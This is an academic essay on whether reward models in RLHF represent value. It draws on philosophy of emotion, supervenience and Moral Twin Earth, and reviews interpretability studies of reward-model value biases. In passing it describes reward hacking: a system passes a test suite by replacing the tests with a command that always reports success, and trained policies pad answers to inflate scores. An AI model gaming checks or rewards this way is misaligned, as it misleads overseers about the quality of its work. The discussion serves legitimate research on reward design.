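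A guidebook that lists a museum as open on Mondays misrepresents its opening hours if the museum is closed that day. Similarly, the padded answer's score misrepresents quality only if it represents that answer as better than it is, and a score that merely leaves quality out does not do this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward function that adds up rewards for separate moments cannot easily express a desire to keep a promise. Such a function doesn't represent promises at all, so it doesn't represent them as worthless. A model that only counts words likewise doesn't represent irrelevance.

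A sieve with a torn mesh lets gravel into the sand. It fails at its function, which is to keep gravel out, although no part of it represents gravel. In best-of-n sampling, developers use a reward model somewhat like a sieve, to let good responses through and hold back the others. If that is the model's function, a model that lets a padded answer through has failed at sorting by quality, whether or not it represents quality. If its function is instead to predict recorded choices, and raters chose the padded answer, it has worked correctly.

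A bathroom scale that shows 95 kg for a muscular rower may be accurate. A gym that uses the reading to decide who should lose fat will misjudge him, but the fault lies in how the gym uses the scale. Similarly, if the padded answer's score correctly predicts what hurried raters would pick, the mistake lies in developers treating it as a measure of quality. Lambert describes a similar mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Developers train this model to predict accurately, not to help the agent act well, so a more accurate model can lead to worse behaviour.

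A delivery company might use a formula to estimate the weight of parcels from their size. The formula works well on average, but it gives 6 kg for a large box containing a 1 kg pillow. That estimate is poor even if someone with only a tape measure has no better formula.

### A poor estimate needs a target

Engineers usually describe the padded answer's score as something like the estimate for the pillow. *VRM* (2026) warns that the usual training may capture "spurious correlations rather than genuine human preferences". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length as a factor that does not cause the true reward and proposes filtering out such factors. Neither diagnosis depends on a theory of representation.

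*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this fault. A hidden variable, the user's engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content and its length. Preferences depend only on content quality, at two points per unit, plus random noise. The simulated reward model has only a noisy measure of content quality but the exact length, so a regression gives length a weight of about 0.53.

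The paper's remedy is to remove whatever length predicts from both the content measure and the preferences before estimating the reward. This gives length a weight of about zero, which the paper calls correct because, in the simulation, making a response longer without changing its actual content would not change the preference. But the earlier weight of 0.53 was also correct as a prediction of how much higher the preference will be when a response is one unit longer and its measured content is the same.

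Whether the regression was in error therefore depends on what the score was meant to estimate. A statistician can choose that target without finding anything inside the formula that represents it. If she wants to estimate quality, she can calculate how far each score is from the actual quality, just as the company can weigh the pillow and find that its formula was off by 5 kg. In this sense, a system's output can be in error about value even if the system doesn't represent value, so premise 1 is false.

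A defender can reply that premise 1 concerns mistakes, and that the formula makes no mistake when its result is 5 kg out. That reply saves the premise but makes the conclusion less important. Even if the reward model had made no mistake about value, its score for the padded answer could be far from the answer's quality, or show that the model had failed to do its job.

### A marker who grades by length

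A marker has 60 essays to grade in one evening, so he glances at each one's length and gives the long ones high marks. One essay runs to 3,000 words because its writer makes the same point five times. He gives it 72, and he gives a well-argued essay of 1,200 words 55. If a colleague asks which is better, he says the long one, and he means it. He is wrong about which essay is better, even though he responded only to length.

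If the marker replaces the reward model in the argument, premise 2 becomes "a marker who grades by length tracks length and does not represent value", and the conclusion becomes "his high mark for the long essay is not an error about value". That conclusion is false. The mistake is in premise 2, which assumes that what he responds to determines what he represents. Premise 1 can stand, because he does represent the long essay as good.

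The basis of a judgement is whatever leads someone to make it, while its content is what they judge to be the case. Someone who taps a melon and hears a hollow sound may judge that it is ripe. The sound is the basis of her judgement, but the judgement is about ripeness, so she is wrong if the melon is unripe, even though it sounded hollow.

People do not always know the basis of their judgements. The marker may never have thought that longer essays are better, and may sincerely believe that he grades on argument. Johnson (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that bias in both people and programs can emerge from seemingly innocuous patterns of information processing, which makes it hard to identify. Testing the marker with padded essays would reveal more about the basis of his judgements than asking him. It would not reveal their content, because a marker who judged essays to be good and a clerk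 who sorted them by length could give identical results.

The example depends on the marker's sincerity. A cynical marker might know that the long essay is repetitive and give it 72 anyway so that he can finish by midnight. He isn't mistaken about its quality, but the mark is still wrong, because the university uses marks to report how good essays are. A reward model's score could be wrong in the same way, and its content would then come entirely from the people who use it. The lazy marker, unlike the cynical one, has a state of his own that is wrong about the essay.

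One objection is that the lazy marker represents value only because he has abilities he didn't use that evening. He has read good and bad essays before, and if he had read these two he would have preferred the short one. But someone who had called things "good" all his life solely because they were long, and kept doing so when others objected, may simply mean "long" by "good".

The objection is fair, and it limits what the example can establish. A single judgement can be based on length and still be about quality, but a person who only ever responded to length might have no thoughts about quality at all. The 2023 DeBERTa reward model, which couldn't tell correct mathematics solutions from wrong ones of similar length, resembles this person, at least in mathematics. The newer models usually could tell them apart, so they have something that might serve the same role as the marker's wider abilities.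 For these models, showing that length raised the score of one answer doesn't settle what the score represents.

### What the marker can do and a ruler cannot

A ruler's reading also depends on length. If a college graded essays by measuring each stack of pages with a ruler, the ruler would make no judgement, and the mistake would be the college's. The marker differs from the ruler in what he can do with a grade.

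When a colleague shows him the repetition, he can take back the 72 by lowering it to 50 and accepting that the first mark was a mistake. Cappelen and Dever discuss the related idea that asserting something involves a commitment to withdraw it under certain conditions. Producing a new number isn't enough to withdraw the old one. A speedometer shows a lower speed when the car slows down, but the earlier reading was correct.

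Developers normally use only the score a reward model gives at the end of a response, but the network can compute one after each token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares these running scores with the final one. The score often jumps by a large amount at the final token, which marks the end of the response. The paper explains that until then the response could still continue with something right or wrong. It also finds that the gap between the running score and the final one is correlated with the running score, so the running score doesn't make full use of the text so far.

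If the running score is a forecast of the final one, then when it falls at the start of the padding, the earlier forecast may still have been reasonable given the text up to that point. The later score replaces it without anything in the model representing it as mistaken. The fall may look like taking back a grade, but the marker treats 72 and 50 as competing answers to the same question, so he has to give one up.

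Training comes closer to correction. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a larger system may tend to correct a network if it treats the network's response as an error. That could justify describing the network by the algorithm it is being pulled towards rather than the one it carries out. A reward model in training belongs to such a system, because a mismatch between its score and the label changes its weights. However, the system corrects the model towards the labels, even mistaken ones, so the correction gives more support to the claim that the model represents choices than to the claim that it represents quality.

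After training, a reward model's weights stay fixed unless developers change them. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their models on pairs in which the response with jargon or padding was marked as worse, so people can correct a reward model by a better standard than the original labels. But this doesn't show that the model can retract a score, any more than recalibrating a scale shows that the scale can retract a reading.

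The marker can also draw conclusions from a grade. He judges that an essay is good and infers that its writer understood the topic and should be considered for a prize. If he then learns that the student copied it, he gives up both conclusions but can still think that the essay is good. A reward model's last layer outputs a score, which a program uses to select responses or train a policy, and no later part of the reward model uses the score as a premise. The scores never rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but this isn't a sign of reasoning, since a ruler's readings are consistent in the same way.

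Reward models do better at counting reasons against a grade. A factual mistake may lower the score while extra length raises it, and the total reflects both. But a balance with weights in each pan does the same. Unlike the balance, the marker can also stop counting the extra length in the essay's favour once he notices that the added pages repeat each other.

Some designs have part of this flexibility. In *VRM*, the reward model computes the weights of objectives such as safety from the prompt, so safety counts for more when a prompt invites a harmful response. It combines these weights with features such as coherence and relevance. Researchers could test an ordinary reward model by adding 100 words of useful detail to one copy of an answer and 100 words of irrelevant history to another. If the score rose for the detail and fell for the history, the effect of the extra length would depend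 on what the added text said. It would still be unclear whether the model treated the irrelevance as a reason against the answer or had just learned that answers with such text tend to lose comparisons.

An ordinary reward model therefore has little of what makes the marker's grade a judgement. But a frog can't take anything back either, and on Millikan's theory it still misrepresents a pellet as food, so representation may not require the marker's abilities. The reward model's lack of them is a strong reason to deny that it judges an answer as a person does, but a weaker reason to deny that it represents the answer as good.

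### Whose error it is

Perhaps only the developers are mistaken, because they read a high score as a sign of quality. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar reply from a sceptic about AI content, who thinks that only the doctor or the programmer says anything, not the program. A doctor who reads out a program's diagnosis vouches for it. If she tells a patient that he has an illness he doesn't have, her statement is false whatever the program's output meant.

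Nobody vouches for most reward scores in this way. During training, a program passes them to the policy, and no developer forms an opinion of the padded answer about temperature. If developers are mistaken, they probably hold a mistaken general belief, such as that high-scoring responses will remain good as training continues. That belief can be false even if most high scores are deserved.

Developers may not even have a false general belief. They may know that the score overrates long answers and use it anyway, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because they have nothing better. The trained model can still learn to pad its answers. *Reward Function Design* defines "outer misalignment" as rewarding behaviour "immediately contrary to what the programmer was going for", or penalising behaviour the programmer wanted. In one of its examples, code is rewarded for passing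 a set of tests, and a system can score highly by replacing the tests with a command that always reports success. This kind of failure requires the programmer to have an aim, but not to believe that the resulting code is good.

The raters may also be at fault. If they skimmed the padded answer and thought it was better, they made an error about value, and a reward model that predicts their choice reproduces the effects of that error. Correcting the developers' beliefs would not improve the labels. But if the raters would have picked the short answer, they made no mistake, and the reward model predicted their choice badly.

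The remedy depends on the diagnosis:

| The padded answer's score is | What developers should change |
|---|---|
| A misrepresentation of quality | The internal state that represents quality, or the way the score depends on it |
| A failure to perform a function | The reward model, after testing whether its chosen responses help users |
| An accurate prediction of choices, used to measure quality | The use of the score, or the conditions under which raters choose |
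| A poor estimate of quality | The features the model uses, or how well it measures them |

If the score predicts hasty choices accurately, more labels from the same hurried raters will not help. Developers could give raters more time or stop optimising the policy sooner. If the network misrepresents quality, they first have to find which of its states does so. Landau and Keren say that a full account of what a model represents would identify the states that carry the content and explain how they contribute to success and failure in the task. Developers can repair a poor estimate without identifying those states, because they can check the scores against a separate measure of quality.

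Removing length from a poor estimate has a cost. In the earlier example of a predictor with a noisy reading of quality, giving length a weight of 0.29 cut the average squared error on ordinary responses from 0.50 to 0.43. Now suppose that a policy adds filler unrelated to quality, in amounts that average zero relative to other responses to the prompt and have a variance of v. The error of the estimate that uses length becomes

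0.43 + 0.29² × v

while the error of the estimate without length stays at 0.50. With a variance of 3, the first error rises to 0.67. The two are equal at a variance of about 0.88, and beyond that point developers get a better estimate by ignoring length. A more precise reading of quality would help on both kinds of responses.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes instead that the learned reward and the true reward agree on a limited set of features but may differ in any way on the rest, so errors appear only when responses go beyond the kinds on which the two rewards agree. Its remedy, pessimism, lowers the estimated reward of unfamiliar responses. That should help if a policy starts writing answers unlike any in the training data. It would do much less about a 400-word answer on temperature if the training data were full of 400-word answers and most of them deserved their high scores.

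## Whether sensitivity to ordinary features can amount to representing value

A large dog runs at a woman in a park with its teeth showing, and she is afraid. Her fear responds to the dog's size, speed and teeth, which can be described without appraising the dog. Calling the dog dangerous does appraise it, since a thing is dangerous only if it threatens something worth protecting. But the dog only wants the ball in her pocket, so her fear was wrong if it represented the dog as dangerous. If it only responded to size, speed and teeth, it is hard to find a mistake in it, because the dog had those features.

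The argument that a length-based score cannot be an error about value relies on a contrast between responding to ordinary features and representing value. Philosophers have examined this contrast closely for emotions, which are clearly related to value but respond to things people can see and hear.

### Fear as a perception of danger

According to the perceptual theory of emotion, the woman's fear did represent danger. Tappolet defends this theory in *Value and emotions*. It holds that an emotion is a perceptual experience that represents its object as having an evaluative property. Someone can have such an experience without the matching concept, much as a baby can presumably see a red ball without the concept of red. A fitting emotion is one that represents its object correctly, so fear of a harmless dog is not fitting.

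Much of the support for the theory comes from fears that people don't endorse. Suppose the woman knows this dog and judges that it is harmless, but is afraid anyway. An older theory identified fear with the judgement that something is dangerous, so she would be contradicting herself. *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* points out that such cases don't feel like contradictory judgements. They are more like illusions, as when a straight stick looks bent in water to someone who knows it is straight. Whiting (2012), in *Are Emotions Perceptual Experiences of Value?*, rejects the perceptual theory because anything we perceive must be perceived in some particular way, and he argues that neither the five senses nor feeling can provide one for emotions.

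Fear can also be right or wrong for its object, but this doesn't show that it represents something, because many things can be appropriate without representing anything. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones (2015), in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, give the example of salivation, which evolved to help animals digest food. Salivating is the right response to food, but it would be odd to say that it represents food. Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, adds that taking an umbrella on a rainy day is prudent but doesn't represent anything as prudent.

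### Whether an explanation of fear needs danger

Schroeter and colleagues propose a stricter test. They count a state as a representation only if the best explanation of what a creature does has to mention what the state represents. The tiny magnets in the ocean bacteria described earlier fail this test. A full explanation of the bacteria's movements covers why the magnets respond to a magnetic field, how the field turns the magnets and the bacterium with them, and how the flagella drive the bacterium along. Adding that the magnets represent north, or safe water, explains nothing more.

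Fear of a dog represents the dog as dangerous only if explaining the fear requires an internal state that carries the content "dangerous" and can combine with a representation of the dog. The explanation must also require conditions under which that state is accurate, and these conditions can't depend on how an observer chooses to interpret the state. Finally, the conditions must concern danger, not just a large animal approaching fast.

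Schroeter and colleagues use Tyler Burge's account of vision to show how a system might meet the demand for accuracy conditions. When someone tilts a round plate, the pattern of light on her eye changes from a circle to an ellipse, but she still sees the plate as round. Her visual system computes a constant shape from the changing pattern. This is hard to explain without mentioning the plate's actual shape, which the system can get wrong. Smell, on Burge's account, only registers the chemicals that reach the nose. An animal can find food by moving to wherever the smell is stronger, without representing where the food is.

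If fear worked like vision, it would respond to the same danger under different appearances. A snarling dog behind a strong fence would frighten people less than a quiet one with rabies. Human fear seems to show some of this flexibility, since most zoo visitors are calm in front of the tiger, but knowing about the glass could explain their calm even if fear by itself responds only to appearances. Schroeter and colleagues find nothing in psychologists' theories of emotion that clearly requires fear to track danger the way vision tracks shape.

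They use a child's choice of food to show why the precise content matters. A girl picks ice cream over broccoli because ice cream has tasted sweet before and she likes sweet things. It would be odd to explain her choice by saying that she tasted concentrated nutrients and likes those, even though natural selection probably favoured a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were nutritious. If she wanted nutrients, she should lose interest in artificially sweetened food. Similarly, if someone fears every large, fast animal with teeth, however often such animals turn out to be harmless, saying that her fear represents danger wrongly implies that she distinguishes dangerous animals from harmless ones.

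Schroeter and colleagues conclude that the perceptual theory is hard to defend, but they do not claim that it is false. They accept that fear can be good evidence of danger because the two usually go together. Their test also favours theories like Neander's over theories like Millikan's from the start, because it is limited to how an individual's mind works now, whereas danger is most useful in explaining why fear evolved.

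### A beep that means police radar

Jesse Prinz's theory in *Gut Reactions* (2004) explains how a response to ordinary features could represent danger. The sight of the dog produces a distinctive pattern of bodily changes, including a racing heart, and fear is the perception of this pattern. Fear represents danger because danger reliably causes it and because it has the function of detecting danger. Prinz compares emotions to the beep of a radar detector, which warns drivers of police speed checks. The beep represents a police radar, even though no part of the beep describes one, because police radars reliably cause it and the manufacturer set it up for that purpose.

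*The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* (2024) objects that the radar detector's manufacturer could have picked any other signal, or made the detector beep only when there was no radar. Emotions don't seem arbitrary in this way. The paper describes creatures with inverted emotions, who might feel disgust at beautiful things. On Prinz's theory, their disgust could represent beauty if beauty reliably caused it and the disgust had the right function. But disgust seems a very unnatural way to register beauty.

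A defender could say that disgust doesn't suit beauty because it makes people recoil. The paper replies that an emotion can feel pleasant or unpleasant without producing its usual motivation, as when a reader pities Anna Karenina. It concludes that any perceptual theory must explain why particular feelings suit particular values. It also considers whether feelings might represent values more as pictures do than as words do.

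The objection may show that Prinz left out something important about emotions, but it doesn't show that a state like the beep can't represent value. The word "danger" represents danger even though the connection between them is arbitrary. Schroeter and colleagues raise a more serious problem for theories based on reliable causes. On such theories, fear seems to represent whatever tends to cause it, whereas a thing is dangerous if it warrants fear. Large, playful dogs tend to cause fear without warranting it. Prinz can appeal to the function of fear to exclude them, but he then has to show that this function is to detect danger rather than the features that usually come with it.

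### Evaluation in the attitude

Deonna and Teroni (2022), in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*, agree that fear of a harmless dog is incorrect, but they deny that the fear represents danger. They compare it with belief. Someone who believes that it is raining relies on this when she decides what to do, and she responds to evidence for and against it. In doing so she treats it as true, but she doesn't also have to represent its truth. The woman in the park likewise represents only the dog and some of its features. The evaluation lies in her attitude of fear, which means focusing on the dog so as to avoid it. In earlier work, they described this attitude as a felt readiness of the body, for example to flee or to strike first.

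If they are right, a state can be in error about value without representing value, so the first premise of the argument about length-based scores is false. But not every reaction counts as an evaluation, since someone who became hostile at random would not be treating anything as an offence. Deonna and Teroni think anger counts because it is sensitive to evidence of an offence. For example, it should fade when an apparent insult turns out to be a mistranslation. They accept that this is an empirical claim. If research showed that people became hostile in response to strategic considerations in some cultures and moral ones in others, the attitude would vary too much to explain why anger is correct only when there has been an offence.

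In *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, Rossi and Tappolet (2020) criticise the attitude view. Deonna and Teroni read one of their objections as saying that the view confuses correctness with justification. When a reliable friend tells a man that a relative has died, his sadness is justified, but it is incorrect if the relative is alive. Deonna and Teroni reply that belief has the same structure. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs partly because beliefs are sensitive to evidence, but a belief based on good evidence can still be false.

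Sensitivity to evidence of an offence also seems to require some prior awareness of what is offensive. Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, argues that emotions are responses to values people are already aware of. If we ask a man for his reason for being angry about a remark, he will mention something about it that struck him as offensive, but it makes no sense to ask for his reason for perceiving the remark. Deonna and Teroni think that existing accounts of this prior awareness do not refute their theory. But if anger depends on this awareness, whether and how it represents value still needs to be explained.

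### What an ant has and a watch gear lacks

The perceptual theory and the attitude view can look like two descriptions of the same thing. On the perceptual theory, the woman represents the dog as dangerous, while on the attitude view she represents the dog in a way characteristic of danger. The comparison with belief doesn't decide between them because, as Grzankowski points out, it only rules out danger as part of what she fears. She fears the dog, not the proposition that the dog is dangerous. This is compatible with the perceptual theory, which uses danger to explain what fearing the dog consists of.

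Grzankowski thinks experiments could settle the dispute, because only the perceptual theory requires something in the mind that stands for danger. He explains what standing for something involves by comparing a watch with an ant. A watchmaker designs a gear to turn with the minute hand, and the gear can malfunction by coming loose and spinning freely. Even so, the gear's position doesn't represent the hand's position.

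The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* tracks its distance and direction from its nest, so it can head straight home after finding food. If an experimenter moves it, it walks to where the nest should be and then searches in widening loops. It stops when it finds the nest, but not when it finds a pebble or a leaf. The absent nest can't be guiding the search, so the ant probably has an internal state that stands for home, which it can compare with what it finds.

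If emotions represent value, there should be a similar state for danger that different mental processes can use even when nothing dangerous is present. If the attitude view is right, fear is a way of processing representations of the dog, and there needn't be a separate state for danger. Grzankowski doesn't report an experiment that tests this, but he gives examples of methods that could. One is semantic priming, in which people who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" faster than "tree". Psychologists often explain this as one representation activating related ones.

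To test whether fear represents danger, researchers could check if fear of a dog speeds up people's responses to thin ice but not to rotten meat, which is just as unpleasant. A positive result would be some evidence that fear of the dog and fear of the ice share a state that represents danger, but that state could belong either to the emotion or to the ordinary concept of danger, which most adults also have.

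### No difference in value without some other difference

Whatever emotions represent, people also make judgements about value, and they learn to make them from examples whose ordinary features they can see, hear or read about. Nearly all philosophers accept a principle that explains why such learning can work. The evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, meaning that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way.

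R. M. Hare gave the example of two paintings in 1952. It would make no sense to call one of them good and the other not, while insisting that they are exactly alike in every other respect. The difference doesn't have to be visible. A forgery could be worth less than an indistinguishable original because someone painted it to deceive buyers. Stated more exactly, the principle is

if x and y share all their non-evaluative features, including their relations to other things, then x and y share all their evaluative properties

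The reverse doesn't hold, since a poem and a bridge can be equally good without having much else in common.

Supervenience implies that a complete non-evaluative description of something fixes its value. In principle, then, a list could pair every possible description with the correct verdict. But supervenience doesn't imply that a few features are enough to fix value, or that anyone could learn the list. A machine that looked up its verdicts in such a list would never be wrong, yet it might not represent value. Schroeter and colleagues discuss a robot that uses a giant look-up table to connect its inputs with its behaviour. It might pass for a person, but on the theory of representation they adopt, it has no internal structure that stands for danger.

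### Whether cruelty has a shape

John McDowell argued in 1981 that even if evaluative properties supervene on non-evaluative ones, the things an evaluative term covers may have nothing recognisable in common at the non-evaluative level. Pulling a cat's tail is cruel, and so is reading a shy child's diary aloud. Two acts can't differ in cruelty without also differing in some non-evaluative way, but it doesn't follow that all cruel acts share a feature that someone could recognise without understanding cruelty. McDowell concluded that an outsider who did not at least appreciate a community's concerns might never learn to predict which new acts its members would call cruel.

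Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that this would make evaluative words impossible to learn. In outline, their argument is:

1. People learn the word "cruel" from a finite number of examples, and then apply it correctly to new acts.
2. They can do this only if the cruel acts have something in common that they can pick up from the examples.
3. They can pick it up only through the acts' non-evaluative features.
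4. So cruel acts share a pattern at the non-evaluative level.

Suppose a teacher draws numbers at random and calls them "blib". However many examples a child hears, she can't work out whether 1,052 is blib. If cruel acts had no more of a pattern than blib numbers, examples of cruelty wouldn't help her recognise new cases either.

A follower of McDowell can reject the third step. On this view, the examples are alike in being cruel, and a child picks this up because she already cares about people's feelings. In the same way, people learn the word "funny" by finding things funny, not by studying the features of jokes. But the child's concern must itself respond to something. By supervenience, two acts alike in every other way could not differ in cruelty, so a child who judges cruelty reliably must be responding to other differences between acts.

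Perhaps the pattern is that cruel acts provoke a certain reaction in people with ordinary human concerns. This pattern would be non-evaluative, since psychologists can study reactions without sharing them. But an act can deserve a reaction it doesn't provoke. Crowds once enjoyed watching dogs attack a chained bear, and their enjoyment didn't make the attack any less cruel. McDowell can therefore say that the pattern in people's reactions only roughly matches cruelty, just as what causes fear only roughly matches what warrants it.

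The argument from learning also assumes that people apply the word "cruel" correctly to an unlimited range of new cases. If they are right only about cases fairly similar to the examples they learned from, they may have picked up a pattern that matches cruelty in those cases but not in others. This would explain how they learned the word without showing that cruelty itself has a shape.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument doesn't require a pattern that anyone can state. People recognise faces and grammatical sentences without being able to state the rule they follow. Allowing for patterns that nobody can state makes their conclusion more plausible, but also closer to McDowell's. McDowell could accept that cruel acts share a very complicated pattern, as long as only someone who understood the point of calling them cruel would have a reason to group them together. The remaining disagreement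 is about whether a learner without human concerns could find the pattern from examples alone.

### The same things and a different meaning

Even if such a learner found a pattern that fits every cruel act and nothing else, its word for the pattern might not mean "cruel". In a standard example, the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, but "has a heart" doesn't mean "has kidneys". Two terms can differ in meaning even if they could not possibly apply to different things. Every triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and vice versa, but someone could understand one description without the other.

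In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam into an evaluative case, Moral Twin Earth. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes, which people there call "water", has a different chemical make-up. When visitors from Earth discover this, they don't disagree with the locals about what water is, because the two groups have been talking about different liquids.

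In the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, people on Earth use "right" for acts with the best consequences, while their counterparts use it for acts that comply with certain duties. Both communities use the word in the same way, to decide what to do and whom to blame. A visitor from Earth says that it is right to break a promise in order to help several strangers, and a local says that it isn't. They seem to be disagreeing about the same question. If each word meant the feature that its speakers track, they would both be correct and would have nothing to argue about. So "right" doesn't mean "has the best consequences", even if the two expressions apply to the same acts on Earth.

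Some philosophers doubt that the case shows this much. Janice Dowell (2016) argued that people's intuitions about what the speakers of an imaginary language mean are poor evidence. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) pointed out that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words, because they may be arguing over how to use a word that matters to them. Two words can also differ in meaning but refer to the same property. Jackson holds that they do so whenever they necessarily apply to the same things, as "equilateral" and "equiangular" do for triangles. On his view, a learner that represented the right pattern would represent the property of cruelty, though it might not represent it as cruelty.

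The perceptual theory of emotion explains the disagreement differently. Schroeter and colleagues note that if everyone's fear represented the same property, people could mean the same thing by "dangerous" even when they could not agree on which things are dangerous. But this explanation works only if the perceptual theory can meet their challenge.

### What a scorer would need

These positions set different conditions for a reward model, or any other system that scores responses, to represent quality.

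| Position | What the scorer would need |
|---|---|
| Prinz | A score that good responses reliably cause and that has the function of detecting them |
| Schroeter and colleagues | Scores that nobody can fully explain without saying that the scorer represents quality |
| Deonna and Teroni | No representation of quality, but an attitude that is sensitive to evidence of it |
| Grzankowski | An internal state that stands for quality and that several processes can use |
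| Jackson, Pettit and Smith | A grasp of the pattern that good responses share |
| McDowell | Enough appreciation of people's concerns to see why they group responses as they do |
| Horgan and Timmons | A use for the score in deciding what to do, besides tracking the right features |

Prinz's condition is the easiest to meet, although whether a score meets it depends on the score's function, which could be to predict raters' choices. To meet the condition set by Schroeter and colleagues, a scorer might have to recognise the same quality in different presentations, as vision recognises the same shape from different angles. It would give a correct method for converting temperatures about the same score in plain prose or in a table, and a much lower score if one number were wrong. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested do this only partly, since padding a correct mathematics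 solution made them less likely to rank it above a wrong one. Even perfect consistency might show only that a model represents correctness, which is not an evaluative property.

Reward models learn from a finite number of preference pairs and then rank many new pairs as raters would, so some pattern in the texts must correlate with raters' choices. This supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but it doesn't refute McDowell. Reward models start out as language models trained on text by people with ordinary human concerns, so they may have picked up traces of those concerns along with the vocabulary. McDowell would expect a scorer without those concerns to fail on unfamiliar kinds of response. Reward models often do, but so would a scorer that had learned a complicated pattern imperfectly.

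Moral Twin Earth has a close parallel in reward models. Suppose one team's raters like thorough answers and another's like brief ones, so the teams' reward models rank a padded answer differently. Each team uses its scores to train a policy to write better responses, and this shared use is a reason to say that the scores conflict about which answer is better. But the teams, rather than the reward models, use the scores to decide what to do, so the conflict may exist only between the teams.

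The score also affects a policy in much the way that the pleasantness of a feeling affects people and animals, who seem to use it to compare very different options. In *On Valence*, Carruthers defends the view that this pleasantness represents how good something is for the creature, against the view that it is a command such as "more of this!" If a reward score were only a command to the policy, it could have bad results, but it could not be inaccurate.

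Grzankowski's condition is the only one in the table that directly concerns the inside of the network. A scorer with an internal state that represents quality might use it both to compare two answers and to pick out the faulty sentence in one of them. A large enough look-up table could produce the same outputs without any such state, so correct rankings alone, however many, cannot establish that a reward model has one.

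## What the inside of reward models shows

Anyone who runs an open reward model can record its activations, so researchers can look inside it for a state that represents quality. Good evidence for such a state would have four parts:

1. A simple classifier can tell good responses from bad ones using only the activations.
2. Changing the part of the activations that the classifier relies on changes the score.
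3. The same part distinguishes good responses from bad ones in subjects that the researchers did not use to find it.
4. Length, formatting, stock phrases and other surface features do not explain these results.

A successful classifier is weak evidence by itself. If a network's activations encoded only the length of an answer, a classifier could still use them to pick the better answer more often than chance. Activations can also contain information that has no effect on the score. For example, they probably show whether a response is in French, even if the reward model scores French and English answers alike.

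Researchers can test whether the score depends on the activations by intervening on them, as Fein and colleagues did when they deleted the directions for length and hedging. But even a state that passed all four tests might represent which answer raters would pick rather than which answer is better, since raters usually pick the better one. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need responses that raters predictably misjudge.

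### Love and freedom

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data. The highest-scoring token was "LOVE" for the Gemma model and "freedom" for the Llama model.

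The lowest scores differed too. The Gemma model gave them mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of computer code, although "homosexuals" had its second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minorities are unusually common in the unsafe responses that preference data mark as rejected. If so, these words are proxy features, because they were a sign of a bad response in the training data and lower the score even when the surrounding text is inoffensive.

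Among the ten models, those with the same starting model tended to rank the tokens similarly. The starting model alone explained 27% of the variation in similarity. In a regression that also included the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, however, the starting model had a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for position. Ten models are too few to separate these influences, especially because the three largest Gemma models held the three highest positions.

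Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference more carefully in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They took 263 words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. They ranked the words by the scores the same ten models gave them as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

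When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words of communion higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. If the rankings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Llama models favored agency only in comparison with Gemma models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary included an average of 3.7 words of communion and 2.3 of agency, while those of Gemma models included five of communion and none of agency.

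On prompts for the worst thing rather than the best, the difference reversed, and Llama models ranked words of communion higher than Gemma models did. The score therefore depends on the question as well as the word, since a fixed bonus for "love" would raise its score on both kinds of prompt. Words for authority, loyalty and sanctity behaved as if they had a fixed bonus. Llama models ranked words for authority higher on both kinds of prompt, and Gemma models did the same with words for loyalty and sanctity.

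### Where the difference comes from

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models from which the reward models were built. Using 82 of the nouns, they compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to each word as an answer. Llama ranked agency higher and Gemma ranked communion higher, and the pattern again reversed when the question was about the worst thing. These differences were present before either company trained its model to follow instructions.

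They also treated the gap between the two language models as a reward. Under the penalised objective described in the first section, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r/β), apart from a constant for the prompt. Working backwards, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

r(answer) = β × log(Llama's probability of the answer / Gemma's probability of it) + constant

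This formula can give enormous values to tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. For example, if Llama gave an answer a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gave it 0.1, the result would be 0.25 × log 4, or 0.35. Of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap usually grew with the size of the models. These comparisons used only the prompt about the greatest thing ever.

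The most convincing evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, because they could keep everything except the starting model the same. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. A third starting model, Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and the gap between Qwen and each of the others remained after 100,000 pairs.

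Two reward models from another developer still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

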